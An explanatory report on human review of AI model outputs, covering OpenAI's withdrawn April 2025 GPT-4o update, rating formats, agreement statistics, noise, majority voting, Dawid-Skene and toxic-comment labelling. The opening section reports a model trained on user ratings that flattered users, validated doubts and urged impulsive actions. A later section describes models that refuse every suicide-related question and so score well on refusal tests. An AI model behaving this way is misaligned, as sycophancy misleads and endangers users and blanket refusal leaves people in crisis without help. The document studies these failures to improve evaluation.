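# Human review of AI model outputs: subjective and high-stakes judgements, and the use of several reviewers

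## What human review is and when a model's output needs it

In human review of AI output, people judge what a model has produced, such as whether a reply is correct, safe, useful or insulting. Developers use these judgements to train models, to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and to check their automatic tests. Researchers use them to compare models. The literature calls these people raters, annotators or labellers, and this report calls them all "reviewers". An "item" is whatever a reviewer judges, whether a comment, a reply or a whole conversation. Much of what a model writes has no answer key, so someone has to read and judge it. Reviewers often disagree, so developers commonly ask several to judge the same item.

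### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release. In offline evaluations, the model answered a fixed set of questions and was scored on areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also covered answers about suicide and health. In A/B tests, a small number of users got the new version, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies, and how much they used the product.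 Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a "vibe check".

The April update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results. It chose to release the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to roll the model back fully to the previous version.

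Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some of them worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a clearer warning, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. That is much more specific than a feeling that something is off, though both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

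Human judgement was on both sides of the decision. The users in the A/B test were reviewers too, and there were surely more of them than expert testers. The users reported which replies they liked, while the testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and judged the model against it. User ratings had also shaped the update itself. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward a model in training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the affair includes in its definition of sycophancy replies that exploit "quirks in the human evaluators". That description fits this case because people enjoy agreement, and training on their ratings teaches the model to agree with them.

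OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative or A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks by people, test specifically for sycophancy, release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and announce even small updates.

Those tests appeared in August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which makes a low test score less surprising. In OpenAI's own early measurements of live traffic, which are somewhat better evidence, sycophantic replies from the faster GPT-5 model fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October OpenAI's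 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for replies to users who show signs of psychosis or mania. By October 2026 researchers outside the company had also found newer models safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, with 13 lawsuits pending against the company over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users.

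### When a person has to judge

Many model outputs don't need human review. If a user asks for 17 times 24, a program can compare the model's answer with 408, and a human reviewer would add only expense and occasional mistakes. Human review is needed in four circumstances, and many outputs meet more than one of them.

A conversation's harmful purpose may be implied rather than stated. Business Standard describes an example from research published in November 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own, so a filter for forbidden words would catch nothing, but someone who reads the whole exchange can see a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore recommends judging complete conversations, and under its method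 a model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. An automatic grader might learn to spot such a plan, but a person has to establish that the conversation is a scam before anyone can test the grader on it.

The standard itself may be in dispute. In an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam asks whether a customer-service bot should offer an unhappy customer a refund at once or try to fix the fault first. No fact settles this. Tallam argues that the business has to decide, and that leaving the matter to a majority vote among contracted reviewers is an abdication. OpenAI faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. In its first statement on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. Reviewers can show what different people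 want from a chatbot, but they have no special authority to choose between those people.

An error may do serious harm, for example in a reply to someone who is thinking about suicide. A test that counts refusals gives its top score to a model that declines every question on the subject, even though that model leaves the person without help. Caroline Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that simply declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Judging whether a particular reply would help requires a reviewer who knows what helps people in crisis. Even rare mistakes matter, since ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users.

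Human review may also be needed when no automatic check has been shown to work, as with sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, examines another case. Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the model could not do this mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A survey of so few people, all with an interest in the outcome, is weak evidence, but saturated tests would have been weaker.

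This last circumstance can be temporary. Anthropic gives the example of Descript, a company whose AI agent edits video. Descript first graded the agent's work by hand, then switched to model graders (AI models that judge another model's output), which people now check periodically.

### Forms of review and kinds of reviewer

Tallam gives another example of how much the form of a review matters. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. Under a pass-or-fail judgement, one reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. The reviewers disagree about the answer's purpose, though they agree on every fact in it.

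A rating scale, say from 1 to 5, lets both reviewers record something in between. But one person's 3 may be another's 4, and a 3 does not show what was wrong. A rubric addresses this with written criteria, such as whether the answer states the eligibility rules correctly and whether it gives the deadline. Reviewers mark each criterion, so their marks show where the answer fails, provided the rubric has a criterion for that fault. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses criteria that physicians wrote. In a comparison, the reviewer sees two outputs and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than giving a number, and it suits qualities that are hard to define, such as tone. But a comparison only ranks the outputs, so one answer is still picked as better when both omit the deadline.

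No single form of judgement dominates in research. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts written by AI models. Binary judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, comparisons of two outputs in 22%, Likert scales (typically graded from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in 22%, and numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used more than one form.

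Reviewers also vary. Crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through an online platform, are quick to recruit and can stand in for a broad public, but they usually get little training and may know nothing about the subject. Trained raters practise on one rubric first and work with it for longer, which makes them more consistent but also attaches them to one reading of the rules. A domain expert such as a physician or a lawyer can spot a fluent answer that is wrong. Members of an affected group know how an output comes across to the people it concerns, which experts may not. In Tallam's example, a department official can tell whether the chatbot has quoted a rule accurately, and a citizen can tell whether people could follow the instructions.

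Of the 284 papers, 29% gave no information about the reviewers' backgrounds. Of the rest, half used reviewers described as domain experts, 31% used students, and in 13% the researchers judged the outputs themselves, which is a conflict of interest when they are testing their own system.

Mei and colleagues trained three contributors to review papers using a list of 37 questions. The contributors first met the two lead authors to go over the questions. Each then reviewed the same 10 papers alone, compared answers with the lead authors, discussed the differences and tried again on 5 more papers. During the training, the team rewrote definitions that people had interpreted differently. This joint practice, called a calibration session, took three weeks.

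### Measuring agreement

Among the papers that gave the number of reviewers, the median was three. Only about half of the papers with more than one reviewer reported how much the reviewers agreed. Those that did used a handful of statistics, which can show very different levels of agreement for the same judgements.

Percent agreement is the simplest. It is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same judgement, or, with more reviewers, the share of matching pairs of judgements. Suppose that reviewers A and B each mark the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, with this result:

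| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| A: unsafe | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 replies, so percent agreement is 88%. That sounds comfortable, but most of the replies are plainly safe, and two people who said "safe" most of the time without reading anything would agree often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each reviewer called 86% of the replies safe. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "safe" on 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of replies and both "unsafe" on 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0%. Chance agreement is therefore about 76%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

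kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers commonly call a value near 0.50 moderate, though the cut-offs are only convention. In the table, at least one reviewer called 20 of the replies unsafe, but both did so for only 8 of them. If the purpose of the review is to find unsafe replies, the 88% figure overstates how well the reviewers agree.

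Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the reviewers still have 12 disagreements, six each way, but agree on 44 safe and 44 unsafe replies, percent agreement is still 88%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.76. Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Mei and colleagues report that their own contributors matched the lead authors' agreed answers on yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. On multiple-choice questions the match was only 69%, yet kappa was 0.52, because guessing succeeds less often when there are more options. (Both pairs of figures come from only five papers.) A kappa is hard to interpret without the percent agreement, and comparing kappas across different sets of items is risky.

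Cohen's kappa handles two reviewers at a time, and in its basic form it treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha relaxes both limits. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected figure comes from pooling everyone's ratings and pairing them at random. Alpha works for any number of reviewers, even if some have skipped items. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. On a five-point scale, a common choice is the squared difference, so the distance between a 4 and a 5 is 1, and the distance between a 1 and a 5 is 16. With two reviewers and plain categories, alpha is close to kappa, and for the table above it is again 0.50.

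The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from reviewers and error)

If the quality of the replies accounts for a variance of 1.0, differences in strictness between reviewers for 0.3, and everything else for 0.7, the ICC is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5. Researchers calculate several versions, and the choice can change the figure a lot. If one reviewer always scores exactly a point below another, a version that measures only consistent ranking gives 1, while a version that measures whether the scores match gives less. Some versions measure the reliability of a single reviewer's rating and others that of a panel's average, which is normally more reliable. Like kappa, the ICC also depends on the material. When all the replies are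 about equally good, small differences between reviewers are enough to lower it.

### Reliability and validity

All four statistics measure reliability, which is whether reviewers judge consistently. They don't measure validity, which is whether reviewers judge the right thing and judge it correctly. As Tallam points out in the Hindustan Times, five people who share a misunderstanding will agree consistently and all be wrong. Anthropic's example of refusals shows that validity also depends on the choice of what to measure. Reviewers could agree almost perfectly on whether a model had refused to discuss suicide, and their labels would still be a poor guide to whether it had helped anyone. The A/B test of the April update had the same problem. It correctly showed that users preferred the new version, but OpenAI needed to know whether the model was behaving well towards them.

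Some agreement between reviewers is necessary, because a single reviewer's label is worth little if reviewers answer more or less at random. But low agreement can have several causes. Mei and colleagues note that agreement statistics can mix up subjectivity in a task with faults in its design, such as unclear instructions, and the remedies are quite different. Tallam considers four possible causes of disagreement in the chatbot case. If a reviewer overlooked a date, the label needs correcting. If the rubric never mentioned deadlines, it needs rewriting and the earlier batches need rechecking. If the user's question lacked context, the chatbot should have asked for clarification, and the reviewers had no sound basis for agreement. If the reviewers weighed priorities differently, the institution has to choose between them. A kappa of 0.50 is compatible with any of these causes, so somebody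 has to read the items on which the reviewers disagreed.

To establish that a panel's judgements are valid, developers need evidence from outside the panel, such as a specialist's reading of the same items, the experience of the people affected, or what happened after users acted on the output. Developers often skip this step and treat the panel's judgement as the reference label, the answer that counts as correct when they score a model or a model grader. A model that repeats a mistake the reviewers shared is then scored as correct.

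## How several reviewers reduce error, and which errors remain

Adding reviewers helps when they make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one who is wrong, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make. The benefit to a developer of adding more reviewers therefore depends on where the errors come from.

### Noise and shared bias

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and divide it into three parts. Level noise is a difference in general leniency or severity. In a panel that scores a chatbot's medical answers from 1 to 5, for example, one reviewer might average 3.9 and another 3.1 on the same answers. Pattern noise comes from people's reactions to particular items. The more lenient reviewer may still be the harsher of the two whenever an answer leaves out a warning. Occasion noise is variation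 within one person, who might give the same answer a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Friday. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Sibony and Sunstein, in their summary of *Noise*, write that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three kinds of noise, larger than differences in severity. They also cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

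An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers by running a "noise audit", which Kahneman describes in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. People who do the same job all judge the same realistic cases, and the organisation measures how much their judgements differ. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found something like 55%. A developer could do the same by giving every reviewer the same 50 replies and slipping some of them in again a few weeks later. Differences between the reviewers' averages would show level noise, differences between a reviewer's first and second judgements of the same reply would show occasion noise, and the rest of the disagreement would be pattern noise.

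A noise audit can't detect shared bias, because reviewers who all make the same mistake don't vary. Yet bias counts towards the total error in just the same way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose reviewers score confident-sounding answers half a point too high on average, so that bias² is 0.25, and one reviewer's noise has a variance of 0.40, made up of 0.10 from level, 0.25 from pattern and 0.05 from occasion. A single reviewer's mean squared error is then 0.65. Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers cuts the noise to 0.10 and the total to 0.35. Averaging forty cuts the noise to 0.01, but the total is still 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from bias.

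Some variation between reviewers isn't error. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and the same is true of some judgements of AI output. A reviewer who recognises a slur that her colleagues have never heard will look like a source of pattern noise in an audit, and averaging her score with theirs will remove most of the information she adds.

### Majority vote and Condorcet's theorem

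Yes-or-no judgements are usually combined by majority vote. Suppose that each of three reviewers is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such reviewers, the majority is right on 94.2%.

By the same arithmetic, adding reviewers makes a majority vote less accurate when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of recognising a coded insult, a majority of three recognises it 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%, so the developer would get better results from one reviewer.

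The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, which assumes that voters choose independently between two options and all have the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger (odd-numbered) group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches zero.

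Real panels judge a mixture of easy and misleading items. The last row of this table describes reviewers who are right 90% of the time on plain items, which make up four fifths of the total, and 40% of the time on coded ones:

| Each reviewer's accuracy | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every item | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 40% on every item | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
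| 90% on plain items, 40% on coded ones | 80.0% | 84.8% | 85.7% | 80.0% |

A developer who knew only that these reviewers were right 80% of the time on average would expect a majority vote of five to be right 94.2% of the time, but it is right only 85.7% of the time. Adding more than five reviewers lowers accuracy, because a larger panel is more likely to get the coded insults wrong. These errors are hard to see in the overall figure because the panel is close to perfect on everything else.

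Reviewers can make the same errors without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that people who vote in secret make independent errors, because votes often have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or even the same noise or heat in the room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this applies to jurors in court and to many expert panels. It usually applies to reviewers of AI output too. If the developer shows them only the last message of a conversation, and the clue to its meaning came earlier, they will all miss it, however many of them there are.

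The theorem also applies only when one option is correct, so it does not support a majority vote on a question that no fact settles, such as Tallam's refund case.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of reviewers

For scores, developers usually take the mean. Let each reviewer's error have variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of the mean of k reviewers' errors is built from k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each of which is r s²:

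variance of the mean = [k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s² [r + (1 − r)/k]

More reviewers shrink the term (1 − r)/k, but they leave r alone. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent reviewers who would do equally well:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) r]

At r = 0.3, three reviewers are worth 1.9 independent ones, five are worth 2.3 and ten are worth 2.7. No number is worth more than 1/0.3 = 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied limits of this sort for information sources in general and found that they tend to be "remarkably low". (Whether to spend a fixed budget on more reviewers or on more items is a separate question, which Google's researchers have simulated.)

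The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every item, because correlation measures only how errors vary together. A panel could have r close to 0 and still score everything a point too high.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a rough estimate of r for people. The study used three datasets of short reasoning problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers to each problem. Kohli estimated that ten answers drawn from each 100 were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies an r of about 0.08 to 0.16. Nine AI models on the same problems were worth only 2.2 to 2.5.

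The human figure is probably too favourable. Kohli drew the answers from a common pool, as though the people were interchangeable, so the estimate can't capture a tendency of particular people to err together. The study also treated the majority answer of the 100 as correct, so it didn't count a mistake that most of them made.

Adding reviewers whose errors have different causes can help more than adding similar ones. Suppose ten reviewers come from two professions, five from each, and their errors correlate at 0.3 within a profession and 0.1 between professions. The error variance of their mean judgement is 0.27 times that of a single reviewer, so they are equivalent to 3.7 independent reviewers. A group from one profession, however large, would be equivalent to no more than about 3.3.

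### Decision rules when a miss is costly

A majority vote treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, which is often wrong for high-stakes outputs. Suppose that three reviewers, erring independently, each catch 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. The developer can act when any one of them flags a reply, when two do, or only when all three do. The last two columns apply these rules to 1,000 replies, 20 of which are harmful:

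| Rule | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Caught, of 20 | Wrongly flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flags | 97.3% | 27.1% | 19.5 | 266 |
| Majority flags | 78.4% | 2.8% | 15.7 | 27 |
| All three flag | 34.3% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 1 |

Flagging a reply when any one reviewer objects, rather than when a majority does, catches about four more harmful replies but raises about 240 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the replies concern suicide and a flag only leads to a second look, but it would be a poor rule for deleting users' posts automatically. A developer can also combine the two approaches by letting any one reviewer flag a reply and then sending only the flagged replies, about 285 of the 1,000, to a specialist.

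Shared blind spots weaken the "any one flags" rule the most. Suppose reviewers still catch 70% of harmful replies on average, but they catch 85% of the plain ones, which are four fifths of the total, and only 10% of the veiled ones. The rule then catches 85.2% of harmful replies instead of 97.3%. A majority rule catches 75.7%, not much less than before. A developer who chooses "any one flags" for safety should therefore find out which harmful replies the reviewers tend to miss together.

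### Dawid-Skene: estimating each reviewer's errors

Majority vote and "any one flags" both count every reviewer equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any correct answers. They were thinking of patients' records, where several clinicians may have recorded the same fact differently. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies their model to anaesthetists who rated patients' health and dentists who assessed teeth.

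Suppose four reviewers judge the same 100 chatbot replies. A, B and C are reasonably careful, and D passes nearly everything. The table groups the replies by how the reviewers voted. To keep the arithmetic simple, A, B and C contribute equally to each row.

| Votes of A, B and C | Vote of D | Replies | Chance of harm at the start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag | Flag | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
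| All three flag | Pass | 15 | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Two flag | Pass | 12 | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| One flags | Pass | 9 | 0% | 2% | 23% |
| None flags | Pass | 61 | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Start from the majority vote. The 18 replies with three or four flags count as harmful, and the 70 with one or none count as harmless. The 12 ties count as half harmful. That makes 24 harmful replies and 76 harmless ones.
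2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates from these provisional labels. A flagged all 18 of the clearly harmful replies and 8 of the ties, which count for half, so A caught 22 of 24 (92%). A also flagged 7 of the 76 harmless replies (9%). B and C have the same rates. D caught only 3 of 24 (12.5%) and flagged no harmless ones.
3. Use those rates to work out afresh how likely each reply is to be harmful. For a tie, the case for harm is the share of harmful replies multiplied by the chance of each vote if the reply is harmful: 0.24 × 0.917 × 0.917 × 0.083 × 0.875 ≈ 0.0147. The case against is 0.76 × 0.092 × 0.092 × 0.908 × 1 ≈ 0.00585. The chance of harm is 0.0147 / (0.0147 + 0.00585), or 72%.
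4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle. The ties go to 86% in the second round, 92% in the third and 97% in the end.

D's vote has almost no effect on how the ties are resolved. D passes 87.5% of harmful replies and all harmless ones, so a pass from D is only weak evidence that a reply is harmless. A pass from A, B or C is much stronger evidence, because they pass 8% of harmful replies and 91% of harmless ones. A developer who already knew about D could have ignored D's votes and counted two against one. The algorithm reaches the same result from the votes alone. However, it overestimates the reliability of D's flags, treating each as proof of harm based on only three cases. Many versions of the algorithm add small artificial counts in step 2 to prevent this.

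Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than a majority vote when reviewers differ. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories (2026)*, three annotators labelled each item and made different errors on different classes. A majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels, and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. But the multiplication in step 3 is valid only if reviewers err independently once the true label is fixed, which is usually true of simulated reviewers but not of real ones.

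Shared errors break that condition. *Max-MIG (2019)* gives the example of two junior doctors who learned from the same senior and so make the same mistakes when they label medical images. Dawid-Skene treats their agreement as independent confirmation. In the chatbot example, suppose that A, B and C all overlooked a certain coded insult and only D recognised it. The algorithm would treat D's correct flags as false alarms, and would then give less weight to D's flags on other replies too. When Kohli tried Dawid-Skene on the nine AI models, it was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, against 72.0% for a simple majority. Kohli attributes this to the models' correlated errors.

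The algorithm's starting point also affects its result. From the votes alone, the algorithm can't determine which group of replies is "harmful" and which is "harmless", so it could settle on a solution with the two swapped. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model (2019)* avoids this by starting from the assumption that most annotators are consistent, and *Fast Dawid-Skene (2018)* recommends starting from the majority vote, as in the example. If most of the panel is wrong, either starting point favours the wrong labels.

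Small panels and scattered data also make the model harder to fit. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels (2026)*, votes alone can identify the model for yes-or-no labels only if at least three reviewers' votes carry some information, and even then the procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. If a reviewer has judged only five items, the algorithm has very little data for estimating that reviewer's error rates. The basic model also gives each person one set of error rates, although a reviewer may be good at spotting bad medical advice but poor at spotting insults. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels (2013)* constructs a case where the model's assumptions about the workers are wrong and the majority vote does better. Later versions allow for item difficulty or for groups of similar reviewers,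 but they have more quantities to estimate from the same votes.

### STABLEVAL: does the choice of reviewers change the ranking?

A developer comparing several AI systems may care less about individual labels than about which system ranks highest. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid-Skene to this purpose by keeping the probabilities instead of turning them into a final label for each item. If a reply has a 70% chance of being correct, 20% of being partly correct and 10% of being wrong, and partial correctness earns half a point, the reply scores 0.8. A system's score is the average over its replies. Bonagiri and colleagues call a ranking stable if it stays the same when only a random subset of the reviewers is used. Rankings based on majority votes can be unstable because removing one reviewer can turn a 3–2 vote into a tie.

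They tested the method on four existing datasets of human judgements. Reviewers disagreed most on MT-Bench, in which 65 people judged 960 replies from six models and were unanimous on only 16.6%. When the subset of reviewers changed, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid-Skene and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. With all the reviewers included, STABLEVAL and majority vote ranked the six models in the same order. In two other datasets, which each had only two systems to rank, the rankings never changed under any method. In the fourth, two experts had judged 39 medical summaries, and STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (0.59 places against 0.50).

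In simulations, where Bonagiri and colleagues knew the true scores, STABLEVAL's advantage over majority vote was clearest with adversarial reviewers. When 40% of the simulated reviewers were adversarial, the mean squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0084 under majority vote, 0.0055 under STABLEVAL and 0.0035 under ordinary Dawid-Skene. Majority vote still had a ranking accuracy of 98.8%, against 99.8% for STABLEVAL. With three labels per item, STABLEVAL had a higher error than majority vote, at 0.0057 against 0.0048. Three is the median number of reviewers in the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed, so the typical study has little reason to expect better scores from STABLEVAL. It looks more useful for large panels that disagree a lot.

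Stability is a kind of reliability and does not establish validity. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that stable rankings can be biased. Their method, like Dawid-Skene, needs errors to be independent.

### What review procedures can correct

Some errors are easier to prevent than to correct with statistics afterwards. The simplest precaution is to have reviewers record a judgement before they discuss an item. If they talk first, a confident colleague can persuade the others, and three votes become little better than one. Recording first prevents that influence from raising r, but a shared background or a misleading excerpt can still raise it. Kahneman recommends that a single reviewer likewise judge each aspect of a case separately and leave the overall impression until the end. A rubric with separate criteria encourages this.

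Blinding hides information that could sway reviewers' judgement, such as which company's model wrote a reply or what score a colleague gave it. It corrects biases that reviewers may well share, such as favouring a famous model or their own employer's model. It works less well when reviewers can recognise a model by its style.

Assigning replies to reviewers at random doesn't make any reviewer more accurate, but it stops differences in leniency from consistently favouring one model. Without it, a generous reviewer might score mostly model X and a severe one mostly model Y, and X would look better even if the two were equally good. If every reviewer scores both models' replies to the same questions, differences in general severity cancel out of the comparison. Shuffling the order of the replies stops reviewers' fatigue from consistently counting against the same model.

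Calibration sessions reduce level noise, and also the pattern noise that comes from reviewers reading the rubric differently. But the reviewers may all learn the trainer's mistakes. The junior doctors in the Max-MIG example had been through something like a long calibration session. Comparing the reviewers' judgements with those of a specialist who didn't take part can reveal such mistakes, which a higher kappa after the session can't do.

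Adjudication, in which a further reviewer or the original reviewers in discussion look again at a split vote, catches slips and settles hard cases. If the adjudicator can see who voted which way, they may side with the more senior reviewers. If one person adjudicates everything, that person's bias can affect every disputed label. The greater limitation is that adjudication normally begins with a disagreement, so it misses errors the whole panel shares. Kohli's nine AI models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items in one dataset and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Human reviewers may do better, but the only way to find out is to send the adjudicator some randomly chosen unanimous items mixed in with the disputed ones.

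## Toxic comments and implied insults: reviewers' attitudes in the labels

Websites use AI classifiers to find comments they may want to hide or remove. A classifier learns from comments that reviewers have labelled, for example as "toxic", a loose term for insults, threats, hate speech and other abuse. The reviewers' attitudes can therefore affect how it classifies new comments. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups measured how strongly such labels depend on who gives them. The AI models in their experiments are now old, but most of their findings concern the reviewers.

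### Why word lists fail

The simplest filter searches for forbidden words, so it flags harmless swearing and misses prejudice expressed politely. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used examples of both, including a post that swears about mosquito bites and one that politely states a dislike of black doctors.

Some words are also more or less offensive depending on who says them. A slur that Black Americans have reclaimed may be friendly between two Black friends and abusive from a stranger. A word list can't be used to distinguish these cases, and reviewers may struggle too if they see only the text of the post.

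*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) studies implicit hate speech, which it defines as coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic such as race or gender. Indirect wording lets the writer deny the meaning afterwards. A mild example is the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which on its own could be a joke about one company's recruitment. ElSherief and colleagues knew which hate group it came from, and read it as an attack on Disney for supposedly hiring only foreigners, meaning only people who aren't white.

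They gathered tweets that prominent American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017, and removed those with known abusive words. Three crowd workers then labelled each of about 19,000 tweets. By majority vote, 4,909 were implicitly hateful, 933 explicitly hateful and the rest neither. Research assistants sorted the implicit ones by type and kept 4,153 of them:

| Type | What the writer does | Share of tweets |
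|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presents the majority as the real victims of racism | 35% |
| Incitement | Celebrates the group's power, or praises hateful ideologies | 28% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links a group with crime, terrorism or the like, or denies history | 25% |
| Inferiority | Implies that one group is worth less than another | 6% |
| Irony | Demeans a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 3% |
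| Threats and intimidation | Hints at harm or at taking away rights | 1% |
| Other | | 1% |

Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in the collection contained an expletive, compared with 70% or more in two earlier datasets whose makers had searched for abusive terms. These figures largely reflect how the researchers collected the material, so they do not measure how common veiled hatred is. However, a classifier built from the earlier datasets would have been trained on few examples of it.

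The crowd workers reached a majority on 95.3% of the tweets, but with three reviewers and three possible labels, there is no majority only when each reviewer chooses a different label. All three agreed on just 45.6%. The finer categories were too subtle for crowd workers, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants on seven practice batches, discussing the disagreements after each. The assistants then reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.61, and 0.55 in a check halfway through the work. They also judged that about 15% of the tweets the crowd had voted implicitly hateful weren't hateful at all.

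### Attitudes behind the ratings

Sap and colleagues studied why reviewers disagree about such posts. They recruited Americans with a range of political views and asked them how offensive and how racist each post was, without defining either word. In the first study, 641 reviewers judged the same 15 posts. Five had an anti-Black meaning, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing but nothing worse. In the second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 reviewers judged 571 posts. Six people judged each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black reviewers.

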